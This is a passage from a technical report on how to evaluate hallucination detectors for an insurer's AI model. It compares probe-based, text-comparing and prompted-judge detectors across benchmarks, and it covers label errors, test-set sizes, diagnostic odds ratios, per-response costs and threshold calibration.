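Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) report much better results with a different design in *Grounding Probes*. They ran the source, the question and the finished response through a stand-in model, which they call the observer. They averaged the observer's middle-layer vectors over the response tokens and compressed the average to 512 numbers. They then trained a linear probe on these numbers, using 15,090 RAGTruth responses from all three tasks and six generators.

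They tested the probes with four observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, first on RAGTruth and then, without further training, on HaluEval. The table gives the range of AUROC across the observers.

| Test set | Answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.858–0.870 | 0.770–0.838 |
| HaluEval | 0.837–0.943 | 0.643–0.704 |

The probes kept their accuracy on answers from the new dataset, and three of the four improved. Their accuracy on summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.17, although their training data had included thousands of summaries.

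Part of the contrast may come from HaluEval's planted hallucinations. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small classifier trained on HaluEval and tested with and without the source. Without the source, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on answers, so the classifier can recognise many of the planted answers without seeing the passage.

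The observer probes were never trained on HaluEval, so they couldn't have learned its quirks directly. They might still have relied on general signs of a bad answer, such as implausible wording or unusual length. In RAGTruth, length alone separates hallucinated from faithful answers with an AUROC of 0.712, but it is close to useless on summaries, at 0.515. Length explains little of the best probe's pooled score on RAGTruth, which fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when Rathmayr and colleagues compared responses of similar length. That check doesn't cover HaluEval. The insurer can test for this more directly by removing the passages from its own test examples. If a detector scores almost as well without them, it isn't checking whether responses are faithful to the passages.

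### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is that Rathmayr and colleagues always trained on all three tasks, so they measured transfer to a new dataset, not from answers to summaries. An insurer that has labelled only answers therefore can't rely on their result.

The probes also differed in ways that affect accuracy on any task. Dubanowska and colleagues used only the last token's vector. In tests on 5,000 responses, Rathmayr and colleagues found that averaging the vectors across the whole response raised AUROC by 0.10 to 0.12 compared with the best single token position they tried.

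Overfitting is another likely cause. With the uncompressed vectors of the 14-billion-parameter observer, the probe scored 0.9995 on its training data but 0.801 on the test set. Compressing the vectors raised the test score to 0.894, and stronger penalties on large weights worked about as well. Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probes used 4,096 numbers per response, and RAGTruth has fewer than 900 training responses per task from any one generator, few enough for a probe to memorise easily.

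Given the newer results, Dubanowska and colleagues go too far in concluding that detectors based on a model's internals are unlikely to work on unseen data. Even the weakest HaluEval result, 0.643, is clearly above chance. Their warning about pooled scores is still valid, because the best observer probe's score also falls from 0.894 to 0.859 when averaged over tasks. The insurer also has reason to test summaries separately, since the observer probes were weakest on summaries in RAGTruth and lost the most on them in HaluEval.

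An observer also makes it easier to change generators. *CHORD* (2026) reports that probes trained on one model's activations performed close to chance on another's. But a probe can check text from other generators if the model it was trained on reads that text, as *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) also found. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one generator out of the training data, AUROC on that generator's responses changed by no more than about 0.03. The insurer could therefore replace its generator and keep the probe, but if it replaced the observer, it would have to train a new probe.

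### Detectors that compare texts

Detectors that compare the response with its source might transfer better, since they make the same comparison in both tasks. However, pooled scores can still overstate how well they perform on each task. When Rathmayr and colleagues ran MiniCheck on RAGTruth, its AUROC was 0.663 on the pooled data but only 0.490 to 0.605 on the individual tasks.

*Luna* (Belyi, Friel and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether a detector trained on answers works on summaries. Luna is a 440-million-parameter classifier that started as an entailment model. Belyi and colleagues trained it on about 75,000 retrieval-augmented answers labelled by GPT-4-turbo, and on no summaries, then tested it on RAGTruth.

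The table compares Luna with the larger version of LettuceDetect, which Kovács and Recski trained on all three RAGTruth tasks, and with GPT-4-turbo, which was only prompted. The balanced accuracies are calculated from each detector's precision and recall and the share of test responses that are hallucinated (17.8% of answers and 22.7% of summaries).

| Detector | Trained on | Answers: F1 | Summaries: F1 | Answers: balanced accuracy | Summaries: balanced accuracy |
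|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Answers | 51.3% | 52.5% | 76% | 71% |
| LettuceDetect | All three tasks | 70.2% | 59.7% | 83% | 73% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Neither | 45.6% | 47.6% | 76% | 68% |

Luna's balanced accuracy was about four points lower on summaries than on answers. GPT-4-turbo, which was not trained for either task, dropped by eight points, so there is little sign that training only on answers made Luna worse at summaries. LettuceDetect scored only two points higher than Luna on summaries despite being trained on them, but 64% of its flags were correct, compared with 40% of Luna's. This difference would matter to staff who have to read every flagged summary.

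The detectors also differ in their underlying models, labels and thresholds, any of which could affect the comparison. Starting from an entailment model may also have helped Luna, because that model had already been trained to compare texts before it was trained on any answers.

PsiloQA, another detector trained only on answers, did badly on RAGTruth's summaries, but probably not because the task changed. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested how well several detectors mark the hallucinated words in a response. PsiloQA's F1 was 0.053 on RAGTruth's summaries and nearly as low, 0.072, on its answers. It reached 0.547 on an older set of summaries, where 91% of the examples contain hallucinations. Huang and Lane attribute this pattern to PsiloQA's training data, in which 96% of the answers contained hallucinations. Training on this data led the detector to mark far too much text when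 errors were rare.

A new threshold may fix some of this. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.744 for a different detector trained on PsiloQA and tested on RAGTruth's tokens. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. But this score is pooled, so some of it may come from differences between the tasks. When trained on RAGTruth and tested on PsiloQA, the detector scored 0.634.

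There seems to be no published test of the reverse case, in which a text-comparing detector is trained only on summaries and then used to check answers. An insurer that has labelled only summaries therefore has even less evidence than one that has labelled only answers. None of this work compares two copies of the same model, one trained on each task with equal amounts of data.

### Training on many tasks

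Training a detector on many tasks may keep it from depending on the format of any one of them. The best-known attempt is AlignScore, released in 2023, for which Zha and colleagues trained one small model on many datasets to score how well one text agrees with another. *MiniCheck* similarly argues that checking a summary and checking a retrieval-based answer involve the same operation, comparing a statement with a document.

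Huang and Lane's results give this argument some support. AlignScore's F1 for identifying hallucinated sentences was 0.626 on RAGTruth's summaries and 0.492 on its answers. It was usable on both, whereas PsiloQA scored below 0.1 on each. But AlignScore reached only 0.290 on the business overviews, where just a quarter of the sentences it flagged were hallucinated. Huang and Lane suggest that it had never trained on JSON records and treated sentences based on them as unsupported. The insurer could have the same problem, even with summaries, if its claim files contain form fields or tables.

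More training data doesn't always make a detector better. MiniCheck was trained on fewer examples than AlignScore, but many of its examples were designed to require facts from several sentences. It beat earlier specialised detectors by 4 to 10 percentage points on a mix of summaries, answers and other claims. Choosing examples that cover the errors a detector tends to miss may therefore help more than adding another task.

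*FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) tests several detectors that choose a single layer or a few attention heads and apply that choice everywhere. Fitting them on more datasets helped little, because each detector still ended up with one setting.

Even general-purpose detectors perform unevenly. Si and colleagues list MiniCheck among those that do better on some tasks than on others, which fits its weak results on HalluMix's government reports. LettuceDetect was trained on both summaries and answers, but its F1 for marking hallucinated words was 0.695 on RAGTruth's summaries and 0.307 on FaithBench's.

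A prompted judge avoids the training problem, but its prompt and threshold can still suit one task better than another. In Huang and Lane's comparison, GPT-5-mini with reasoning had the most even scores across six tasks and the highest average for identifying hallucinated sentences, 0.691 against AlignScore's 0.595. But it scored 0.569 on RAGTruth's summaries, below both AlignScore and MiniCheck.

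Training on both tasks is a sensible default for an insurer that can label both, but the evidence doesn't show how much it gains over training on one. The insurer can find out with 600 labelled answers and 600 labelled summaries. It would set aside 200 of each for testing and train three copies of the same model on 400 responses each: one on answers, one on summaries and one on an even mix. Scoring all three on each task separately would show how well a detector trained on one task works on the other, and how much worse, if at all, the mixed detector does on each task than the one trained only on that task.

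## Whether benchmark results hold in a real application

Even a detector trained on both tasks may do worse on the insurer's documents than on a public test set. Belikova and Rykov treat a published score as a measurement of both the detector and the benchmark, because the benchmark determines which errors occur, how people label them and how the verdicts are scored. The same detector can get a very different score on another benchmark.

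### Planted errors

Natural hallucinations are errors that a generator makes on its own, while planted ones are errors that a researcher inserts into a correct text or asks a model to write. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) argues for planting errors because natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable, different for every model and expensive to label. A developer who plants an error knows exactly where it is and can produce new examples at any time, which helps if models may have seen the old ones in training.

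*HaluEval* (2023) used ChatGPT to write responses with deliberate errors, then filtered them to keep the difficult ones. It took the faithful responses from existing datasets. A detector can therefore learn to tell where a response came from instead of whether it contains an error.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tried to tell hallucinated answers from correct ones by comparing only their wording. This reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, but about 0.50 on RAGTruth. The comparison needs the correct answer, which a deployed detector never has, so the result doesn't prove that real detectors rely on wording. Any detector can use length, however, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated responses tend to be longer, in HaluEval as well as in its main datasets.

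*Lost in Speech* (2026) tests the effect of style, using classifiers trained on true articles written by people and false ones written by a language model. When a model reworded true articles without changing any facts, the share that one classifier flagged rose from 35% to 100%. Another classifier flagged 59% of the reworded articles, but 89% of articles with real errors. Anyone who uses a model to plant errors should therefore have the same model reword the faithful examples too. Even then, as *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) points out, a fixed generator produces fixed patterns of error that gradually become easy for a detector to spot.

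A detector trained on planted errors can still find natural ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on errors planted in peer reviews of scientific papers, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews. The detector caught all 20 natural hallucinations, but it also flagged 22.1% of the faithful reviews (about 250), so only about one flag in 14 was correct. With only 20 errors in the sample, the true catch rate could be as low as 83%.

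### Taking the source away

The small HaluEval classifier can recognise many planted answers without their source, but it relies on the source much more for summaries. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* tested this by deleting the source from all three HaluEval tasks and rerunning the classifier without retraining it.

| HaluEval task | F1 with the source | F1 without the source |
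|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Answers | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The researchers conclude that the classifier checks whether the source supports the response. This conclusion is reasonable for summaries. However, the classifier's F1 of 0.73 on HaluEval is not far above the 0.67 that a program would get by flagging every example, since half of them are hallucinated.

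The conclusion doesn't follow for answers. If a detector can score 0.96 without any source, perhaps because the planted answers contain implausible names or numbers, then a score of 0.97 on the same answers is no evidence that the detector uses a source. A detector that doesn't use one would be little help with the assistant's £250, because that is a plausible excess and only a comparison with the policy passage can show that it is unsupported.

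The same classifier did little better than chance on scientific claims paired with evidence from research abstracts. Its AUROC was 0.515, compared with 0.977 on HaluEval, and it flagged nearly every claim.

A classifier that has always received a source may fail without one simply because the input is unfamiliar, which weakens the test. The insurer can avoid this by substituting a passage from an unrelated policy. A detector that compares the answer with the passage should then flag most of the answers that were faithful to their original passages.

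### TRIVIA+

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark that tests detectors on natural errors and long sources. It contains 3,224 answers, 35% of them hallucinated, but no summaries.

The questions and sources come from five public datasets, which include web searches, Wikipedia pages and medical papers on Covid. The researchers first used a large commercial model from 2024, which they could not name for legal reasons, to answer the questions. They kept the questions where its answer shared few words with the reference answer, since those answers were more likely to be wrong. Two open models, Gemma-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, then answered these questions.

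The errors are natural because this filter didn't alter the wording of the answers, but it changed how common errors are, so the 35% can't be used to estimate the base rate in an ordinary application. The commercial model hallucinated in 18% of its answers, and the two open models in 41% and 43%.

Eighteen annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Supplementary sentences were remarks that made no factual claim about the question. In the first round, two people labelled each answer. If they disagreed, two more joined, and then another two if there was still no clear majority. Chen and colleagues then dropped the least reliable annotators and had three people label each of the remaining answers, about two thirds of the total. An answer counted as hallucinated if at least one sentence was labelled contradicted or not mentioned.

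Annotation was hard, and even these labels must contain mistakes. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. Agreement among three annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The table gives the F1 of three detectors and the balanced accuracy calculated from their published precision, recall and accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the extra answers for SelfCheckGPT and was also the prompted judge.

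| Detector | HaluEval answers | RAGTruth answers | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.996 (99.6%) | 0.671 (81%) | 0.663 (74%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 0.825 (82%) | 0.617 (83%) | 0.694 (77%) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.869 (87%) | 0.346 (59%) | 0.675 (75%) |

Fine-tuned Mistral-7B detected HaluEval's planted errors almost perfectly, but was much less successful with natural ones. A failure to transfer between benchmarks can't explain the drop, because Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately on each benchmark's own training examples.

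F1 exaggerates the difference between HaluEval and RAGTruth scores because half of the HaluEval answers are hallucinated, compared with about 18% of the RAGTruth answers. The prompted judge's F1 is 0.21 lower on RAGTruth, but its balanced accuracy is about the same on both. In this comparison, planted errors mainly inflated the scores of the detector that had been trained on them.

The fine-tuned detector's small lead over the judge on RAGTruth is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for Mistral-7B and SelfCheckGPT that gave the highest F1 on the test examples. The judge returned a plain verdict, so it had no such advantage.

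### Long sources

The median source in TRIVIA+ has 2,800 characters and the longest has 94,000. For RAGTruth's answers, the median is 1,200 and the longest is 2,800. Chen and colleagues split the TRIVIA+ results by length:

| | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000–5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned: F1 | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted: F1 | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
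| SelfCheckGPT: F1 | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Share of answers hallucinated | 40.0% | 36.6% | 27.8% |

Every detector in this comparison had a lower F1 on the longest sources than on the shortest, by 0.09 to 0.23. But hallucinations were also rarer with the longest sources, and that alone lowers F1. On TRIVIA+ as a whole, the judge had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 71%. If those rates were the same at every length, its F1 would fall from 0.73 on the shortest sources to 0.64 on the longest. Its actual F1 fell by no more than that, so there is little sign that length made it less accurate.

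Length probably did hurt the other two detectors, Mistral-7B and ReDeEP, whose F1 fell by more than twice as much. Chen and colleagues had left the longest 16% of TRIVIA+'s training examples out of Mistral-7B's training to save memory, so its training included few long sources. With ReDeEP, which reads a model's attention, between 14% and 22% of the test responses needed more memory than a 95-gigabyte graphics processor has.

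There is less evidence on summaries of long documents. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) measured how much six detectors' scores changed when GPT-4o rewrote summaries of science-fiction stories, legal judgments and research papers without changing their meaning. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply on paraphrased legal summaries. MiniCheck's scores barely changed, except when the rewrite used an equivalent negation, such as "not closed" for "open".

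The insurer can run this test on its own summaries without labelling them. A detector that changes its verdict when only the wording changes is a poor choice. Stable scores can still be wrong, though, since a detector that gave every summary 0.9 would also be stable.

### Mistakes in the labels

Labels from a language model are cheap, but they inflate the scores of detectors that resemble that model. Chen and colleagues labelled TRIVIA+ a second time with a prompted language model, whose labels matched the human ones on only 75% of answers. They scored the detectors against both sets.

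| Detector | F1 on human labels | F1 on the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 | 0.763 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.663 | 0.708 |

The judge with examples gained most because it made many of the same mistakes as the labelling model. An insurer that uses a model to label its test set will overrate a judge built on the same model.

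Using the model's labels does less harm in training than in testing. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the model's labels and tested it on human ones, its F1 fell only from 0.663 to 0.643. If the insurer can't afford to have people label everything, it should have them label the test set.

Random mistakes lower a score instead. If a is a detector's true accuracy and a fraction r of the labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is

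a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

With 15% of the labels wrong, a perfect detector would appear to be 85% accurate. The prompted judge, with a true accuracy of 74.9%, should drop to 67.4%. When Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels at random, it scored 66.4%.

Labelling mistakes in benchmarks can change how detectors rank. Seo and colleagues used four language models to find doubtful labels in 14 benchmarks, then had two people check each of the 344 most suspicious examples. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, the 7B MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine detectors. The labels on news summaries changed a lot, with the number of statements labelled unsupported in one set falling from 47 to 21. In the RAGTruth sample, that number fell only from 50 to 43.

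Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, found errors in the other direction in two older sets of summaries. Two of the researchers relabelled the summaries where GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original label did not all agree. They labelled 83% of these as "hallucinated" in one set and 73% in the other. Where both models contradicted the original label, the final label matched theirs in 71% and 87% of cases.

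The relabellers saw the models' explanations first, which may have swayed them. Even so, the two studies together rule out a simple correction, such as assuming that annotators always miss errors.

### Shifts within question answering

A detector's accuracy can change a lot between test sets even if the task stays the same. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, compared detectors on four sets of answers. These are the AUROC scores, with an asterisk where the detector had trained on the same dataset:

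| Detector | RAGTruth | RAGognize | HaluEval | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.919* | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.609 |
| RAGognizer | 0.874 | 0.949* | 0.904 | 0.727 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.781 | 0.833 | 0.949 | 0.763 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 0.631 | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.717 |

LettuceDetect has the highest score on RAGTruth but ranks eighth of the 11 detectors tested on HDM-Bench. An insurer that looked only at RAGTruth would choose LettuceDetect over MiniCheck, even though MiniCheck scores higher on the other three sets.

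Ridder and colleagues trained RAGognizer, a language model with an added detection layer, on their own dataset, RAGognize. They report that it has the highest average score of all the detectors, but that average includes RAGognize. On the other three datasets, RAGognizer averages 0.84 and the probe averages 0.83.

RAGognize also differs from RAGTruth in ways unrelated to a detector's quality. Half of its questions have no answer in the supplied passages, so many of the errors are answers that should have been refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the errors, and one person checked 100 of the responses.

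RAGTruth's question-answering examples and part of TRIVIA+ both take their questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. Good results on both are therefore weaker evidence that a detector will work on insurance policies than good results on two unrelated tests would be.

### Older generators

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of detector on output from 37 language models with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters. Nobody labelled the 37 models' responses for hallucinations, so the study could only check how far the detectors agreed with one another and how their scores changed with the size of the generator. Most detectors agreed only weakly with one another. Without labels, the study is not strong evidence on whether detectors cope with a change of generator.

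Kulkarni and colleagues compared detectors with human labels on existing datasets of dialogue and answers, with responses from ChatGPT and from much older models such as GPT-2. An LLM judge was the most consistent detector, with F1 scores, weighted by class size, from 0.66 to 0.84 across five datasets. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, scored 0.74 to 0.83 on three sets of dialogues but only 0.49 and 0.53 on HaluEval, about the same as guessing. Some other detectors scored well on two of the sets only because they flagged every response and most were hallucinated.

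The study includes no summaries, and the judge labelled GPT-4 is actually the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The results support testing a trained detector on unfamiliar data before buying it, but the insurer can't use them to predict how well any detector will find errors made by a generator from 2026.

### Building a test set

The insurer can find out whether benchmark results hold for its assistant only by testing detectors on its own data. It should draw two separate random samples from the assistant's logs, one of claim summaries and one of policy answers, because a pooled score can hide a failure on one task. The samples should contain errors the assistant actually made. If staff instead created errors by pairing summaries with unrelated claim files, as HalluMix did with public documents, the mismatches would be far too easy to spot.

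Two people should label each response independently, without seeing any detector's verdict, and a senior claims handler can settle their disagreements. Responses that remain ambiguous should keep the label "ambiguous" so that the insurer can score detectors with and without them. Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes per example. At that speed, 400 summaries would take each person about 27 hours, plus the time to settle disagreements.

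How many labels are enough depends on how precise the result has to be. If a detector is right on a share p of n responses, an approximate 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 80%, this gives 72–88% with 100 responses and 76–84% with 400. Four times as many labels halve the width. But sensitivity depends only on the hallucinated responses, and at a base rate of 10%, a sample of 100 has just 10 of them. The next table uses the Wilson interval, which works better for such small numbers.

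| Labelled summaries | Hallucinated | Interval for a measured sensitivity of 80% | Interval for a measured specificity of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 49–94% | 82–95% |
| 400 | 40 | 65–90% | 86–93% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 71–87% | 88–92% |

With 100 labels, the insurer can reject a detector that raises far too many false alarms, but it can't tell whether a detector misses half of the errors or hardly any. With 400 labels, it can rule out that a detector misses half of the errors, but not that it misses 30%.

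Comparing two detectors on the same summaries is more efficient, because only the summaries on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose that, of 40 hallucinated summaries, detector A catches eight that B misses, and B catches two that A misses. A's sensitivity is 15 points higher, but if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. With only 10 hallucinated summaries, a split of five to none would put A 50 points ahead, but a split that uneven would happen about 6% of the time if the detectors were equally good.

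Labelling a larger share of flagged summaries than of passed ones may not reduce the work needed to estimate sensitivity. The detector from the start of this report flags 170 of every 1,000 responses, 80 of them correctly, and misses 20 hallucinations. If staff label 200 flagged summaries and 200 passed ones, they should find about 94 hallucinations in the first group and five in the second. That gives a good estimate of precision. But staff have to estimate the number of misses among all the passed summaries from those five, and the resulting interval for sensitivity is about 63–90%, no better than from 400 summaries drawn at random.

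The insurer should also score short and long claim files separately, using sensitivity and specificity instead of F1 so that a difference in base rates doesn't distort the comparison. If half of the 400 summaries come from long files, that half will contain about 20 hallucinations. With so few, a measured sensitivity of 80% could reflect a true sensitivity anywhere from 58% to 92%, so the test would reveal only a severe weakness on long files. If most claim files are long, or the long ones involve the largest claims, staff should label extra summaries of long files.

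Planted errors are still useful for checking a specific weakness. Staff could change "30 days" to "60 days" in 50 faithful answers and count how many the detector flags. They should report that count separately, because it measures how well the detector finds altered time limits, not how well it finds the errors the assistant actually makes.

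## Comparing detectors by their errors and their price

When the insurer tests two detectors on its own labelled responses, one may miss fewer hallucinations while the other raises fewer false alarms, and their prices may differ. The insurer can't choose between them on an accuracy score alone, because a miss and a false alarm cost it different amounts.

### The diagnostic odds ratio

The diagnostic odds ratio combines sensitivity and specificity in one number. If s is a detector's sensitivity and t its specificity, the ratio is

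[s / (1 − s)] × [t / (1 − t)]

Here s/(1 − s) is the odds that the detector flags a hallucinated response, and t/(1 − t) is the odds that it passes a faithful one. The detector from the start of this report has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so its ratio is 4 × 9 = 36. The ratio is 1 for a detector that guesses at random and has no upper limit.

The measure comes from medicine, where epidemiologists use odds ratios to measure how strongly an exposure, such as smoking, is associated with a disease. *The diagnostic odds ratio* (Glas, Lijmer and colleagues, 2003) proposed using the same statistic to compare diagnostic tests, especially when neither test is better on both sensitivity and specificity.

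The ratio stays the same when the base rate changes, because sensitivity depends only on the hallucinated responses and specificity only on the faithful ones. If the number of hallucinated responses rises from 100 to 300 in 1,000, the same detector catches 240, misses 60, wrongly flags 70 and correctly passes 630. The ratio is (240 × 630) / (60 × 70), which is still 36. Ordinary accuracy does change with the base rate. *Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* describes a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, which also has a ratio of 36. Its accuracy is 80.1% if 1% of patients have the disease and 89.9% if 99% do.

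However, a new generator that makes subtler errors could lower a detector's ratio even if the base rate stays the same. Glas and colleagues similarly warn that, for medical tests, the ratio probably depends on how severe the disease is among the patients tested.

The ratio is also imprecise on small test sets. The standard error of its natural logarithm is

√(1/TP + 1/FN + 1/FP + 1/TN)

where the four counts are the hallucinations caught, the hallucinations missed, the false alarms and the faithful responses passed. Suppose staff label 400 summaries, 40 of them hallucinated, and a detector catches 32 of the 40 and wrongly flags 36 of the other 360. Its ratio is 36, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 15 to 84. A detector with a ratio of 25 could easily be just as good.

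Thomas, Rosen and Vettrivel used the diagnostic odds ratio together with cost in their 2024 comparison of detectors for summarisation and question answering. They conclude that more advanced models can detect hallucinations better, but at a much higher cost, and that an ideal detector would keep its performance across model sizes. That is a sensible goal for an insurer that wants to move to a cheaper model later, although a detector can perform consistently without performing well. In the comparison by Tamber and colleagues, language models' scores varied less on claims than on whole summaries, but the best scores came from whole summaries.

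### Equal ratios with different errors

Two detectors can have the same ratio and make quite different mistakes:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 80% |
| Specificity | 80% | 85% |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Precision at a base rate of 20% | 51.5% | 57.1% |
| Precision at a base rate of 5% | 18.3% | 21.9% |

Precision is ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)], where p is the base rate, s is sensitivity and t is specificity. About half of A's flags are correct when 20% of responses are hallucinated, but fewer than one in five are correct when the base rate is 5%. Staff who find that most flags are false may stop reading them carefully, and the insurer could not foresee this from the ratio or from sensitivity and specificity alone.

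Base rates do vary this much in practice. Dubanowska and colleagues calculated that, in RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 46% of its summaries and GPT-4 in 7.9%. If A kept the same sensitivity and specificity, 78% of its flags would be correct with Llama-2-7B and 27% with GPT-4. Llama-2-7B also hallucinated more often in answers than in summaries, while GPT-4 did the opposite, so the insurer can't assume that answers are always the riskier task.

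An odds ratio that would be considered large in epidemiology may belong to a poor detector. Janes, Leisenring and colleagues (2004), in *Limitations of the odds ratio*, point out that a test with an odds ratio of 3 that wrongly flags 10% of healthy people catches only 25% of the sick. At the same false-alarm rate, a test with an odds ratio of 22.7 catches 72%. A detector that catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags only 5% of faithful responses has an odds ratio of 171.

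### Expected cost per response

To compare detectors directly, the insurer can estimate what each one costs per response:

K + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)(1 − t)F

K is the price of the check, p is the base rate, M is the cost of a miss and F is the cost of a false alarm. M should be the extra cost of missing a hallucination instead of catching it, because staff also spend time correcting the ones the detector catches.

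Suppose a false alarm costs $1 of staff time on either task. A wrong answer about cover could lead to a complaint, so the insurer sets M at $20 for answers. A claims handler who reads a bad summary may still look at the file, so it sets M at $10 for summaries. The base rates are 20% for answers and 5% for summaries. If A and B charge the same price per check, the insurer can leave K out of the comparison:

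| | Cost per answer | Cost per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | $0.76 | $0.265 |
| Detector B | $0.92 | $0.2425 |
| Flag nothing | $4.00 | $0.50 |
| Flag everything | $0.80 | $0.95 |

For detector A on answers, misses cost 0.2 × 0.15 × $20 = $0.60 and false alarms cost 0.8 × 0.2 × $1 = $0.16. Misses are common and expensive for answers, so A is cheaper for them. Detector B is cheaper for summaries because most summaries are faithful, so false alarms account for more of the cost.

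The last two rows are worth calculating for any detector. Sending every answer to staff would cost less than using B and only four cents more than using A. If A's check cost more than four cents, the insurer would save money by having staff review every answer, provided that customers could wait. If they couldn't, F would have to include the cost of the delay.

Few insurers know M precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. A catches five more of every 100 hallucinated responses than B does, but it also wrongly flags five more of every 100 faithful ones. A is therefore cheaper whenever pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means any M above $4 for answers and above $19 for summaries. If the base rate for summaries rose to 10%, A would be cheaper for both tasks at any M above $9.

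The same calculation separates the three judges that Liu, Xue and colleagues tested on RAGTruth, which had almost identical balanced accuracies. These figures use the insurer's assumed costs and base rates, and leave out the price of the check:

| Judge | Diagnostic odds ratio | Cost per answer | Cost per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 39 | $0.47 | $0.30 |
| jev | 23 | $0.94 | $0.24 |
| pplx-decider | 66 | $1.29 | $0.19 |

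The judge with the highest ratio, pplx-decider, is the most expensive for answers. Its ratio is high because it raises few false alarms, and the ratio rises steeply as either sensitivity or specificity approaches 100%. But it misses many hallucinations, and each miss costs $20. The summary column probably understates its cost, because the error rates cover all of RAGTruth and pplx-decider was weaker on summaries.

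### A threshold for each task

A and B could even be the same detector at two thresholds. Suppose a detector's error rates on both tasks change with its threshold like this:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost per answer | Cost per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 60% | $0.56 | $0.41 |
| 0.4 | 85% | 80% | $0.76 | $0.265 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 85% | $0.92 | $0.2425 |
| 0.7 | 54% | 95% | $1.88 | $0.2775 |

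The ratio is about 23 in every row, but the cheapest threshold is 0.2 for answers and 0.5 for summaries. A single threshold of 0.4 would cost the insurer 20 cents more per answer than a threshold of 0.2. Changing a threshold is free, so the insurer should try it before buying another detector. As with prompts, it should choose the threshold on one part of its labelled data and measure the cost on another.

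With calibrated scores, the insurer can calculate the right threshold instead of searching for it. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of hallucinations, so that 30% of the responses with a score of 0.3 are hallucinated. If q is the calibrated probability for a response, passing it has an expected cost of qM and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q)F. Flagging is cheaper when

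q > F / (F + M)

The right threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, for the insurer's answers and 1/11, or 9.1%, for its summaries. A threshold of 50% would be right only if a miss and a false alarm cost the same.

Raw scores are rarely calibrated, and neural networks tend to be overconfident. A common remedy, Platt scaling, fits two numbers a and b to labelled examples and replaces each score x with

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × log(x/(1 − x)) + b))

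The insurer should fit a and b separately for each task. Suppose equal numbers of answers and summaries have a score of 0.3, and 50% of those answers but only 10% of those summaries are hallucinated. Calibrating on the pooled data would leave the score at 0.3, which is too low for the answers and too high for the summaries. As long as a is positive, Platt scaling doesn't change the order of responses within a task, so it can't improve a detector's AUROC on that task.

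Calibrated scores become inaccurate when the base rate changes. If the new errors are as easy to detect as the old ones, the insurer can correct a score by multiplying its odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. When the base rate for answers falls from 20% to 5%, a 50% probability of error becomes about 17%. If the new errors are subtler, this correction isn't enough and staff have to label new examples.

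### Combining scores under a budget

*Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (Valentin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system, developed mostly at Amazon, that addresses both calibration and cost. The system sorts responses into overlapping groups by the similarity of their inputs and outputs, then adjusts the scores until they are calibrated in every group. An insurer with two known tasks can skip the sorting and calibrate each task directly.

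One of their scores shows how a judge with a yes-or-no verdict can still have a threshold. The judge gets a question and an answer and has to reply "True" or "False". If the API returns token probabilities, the score is

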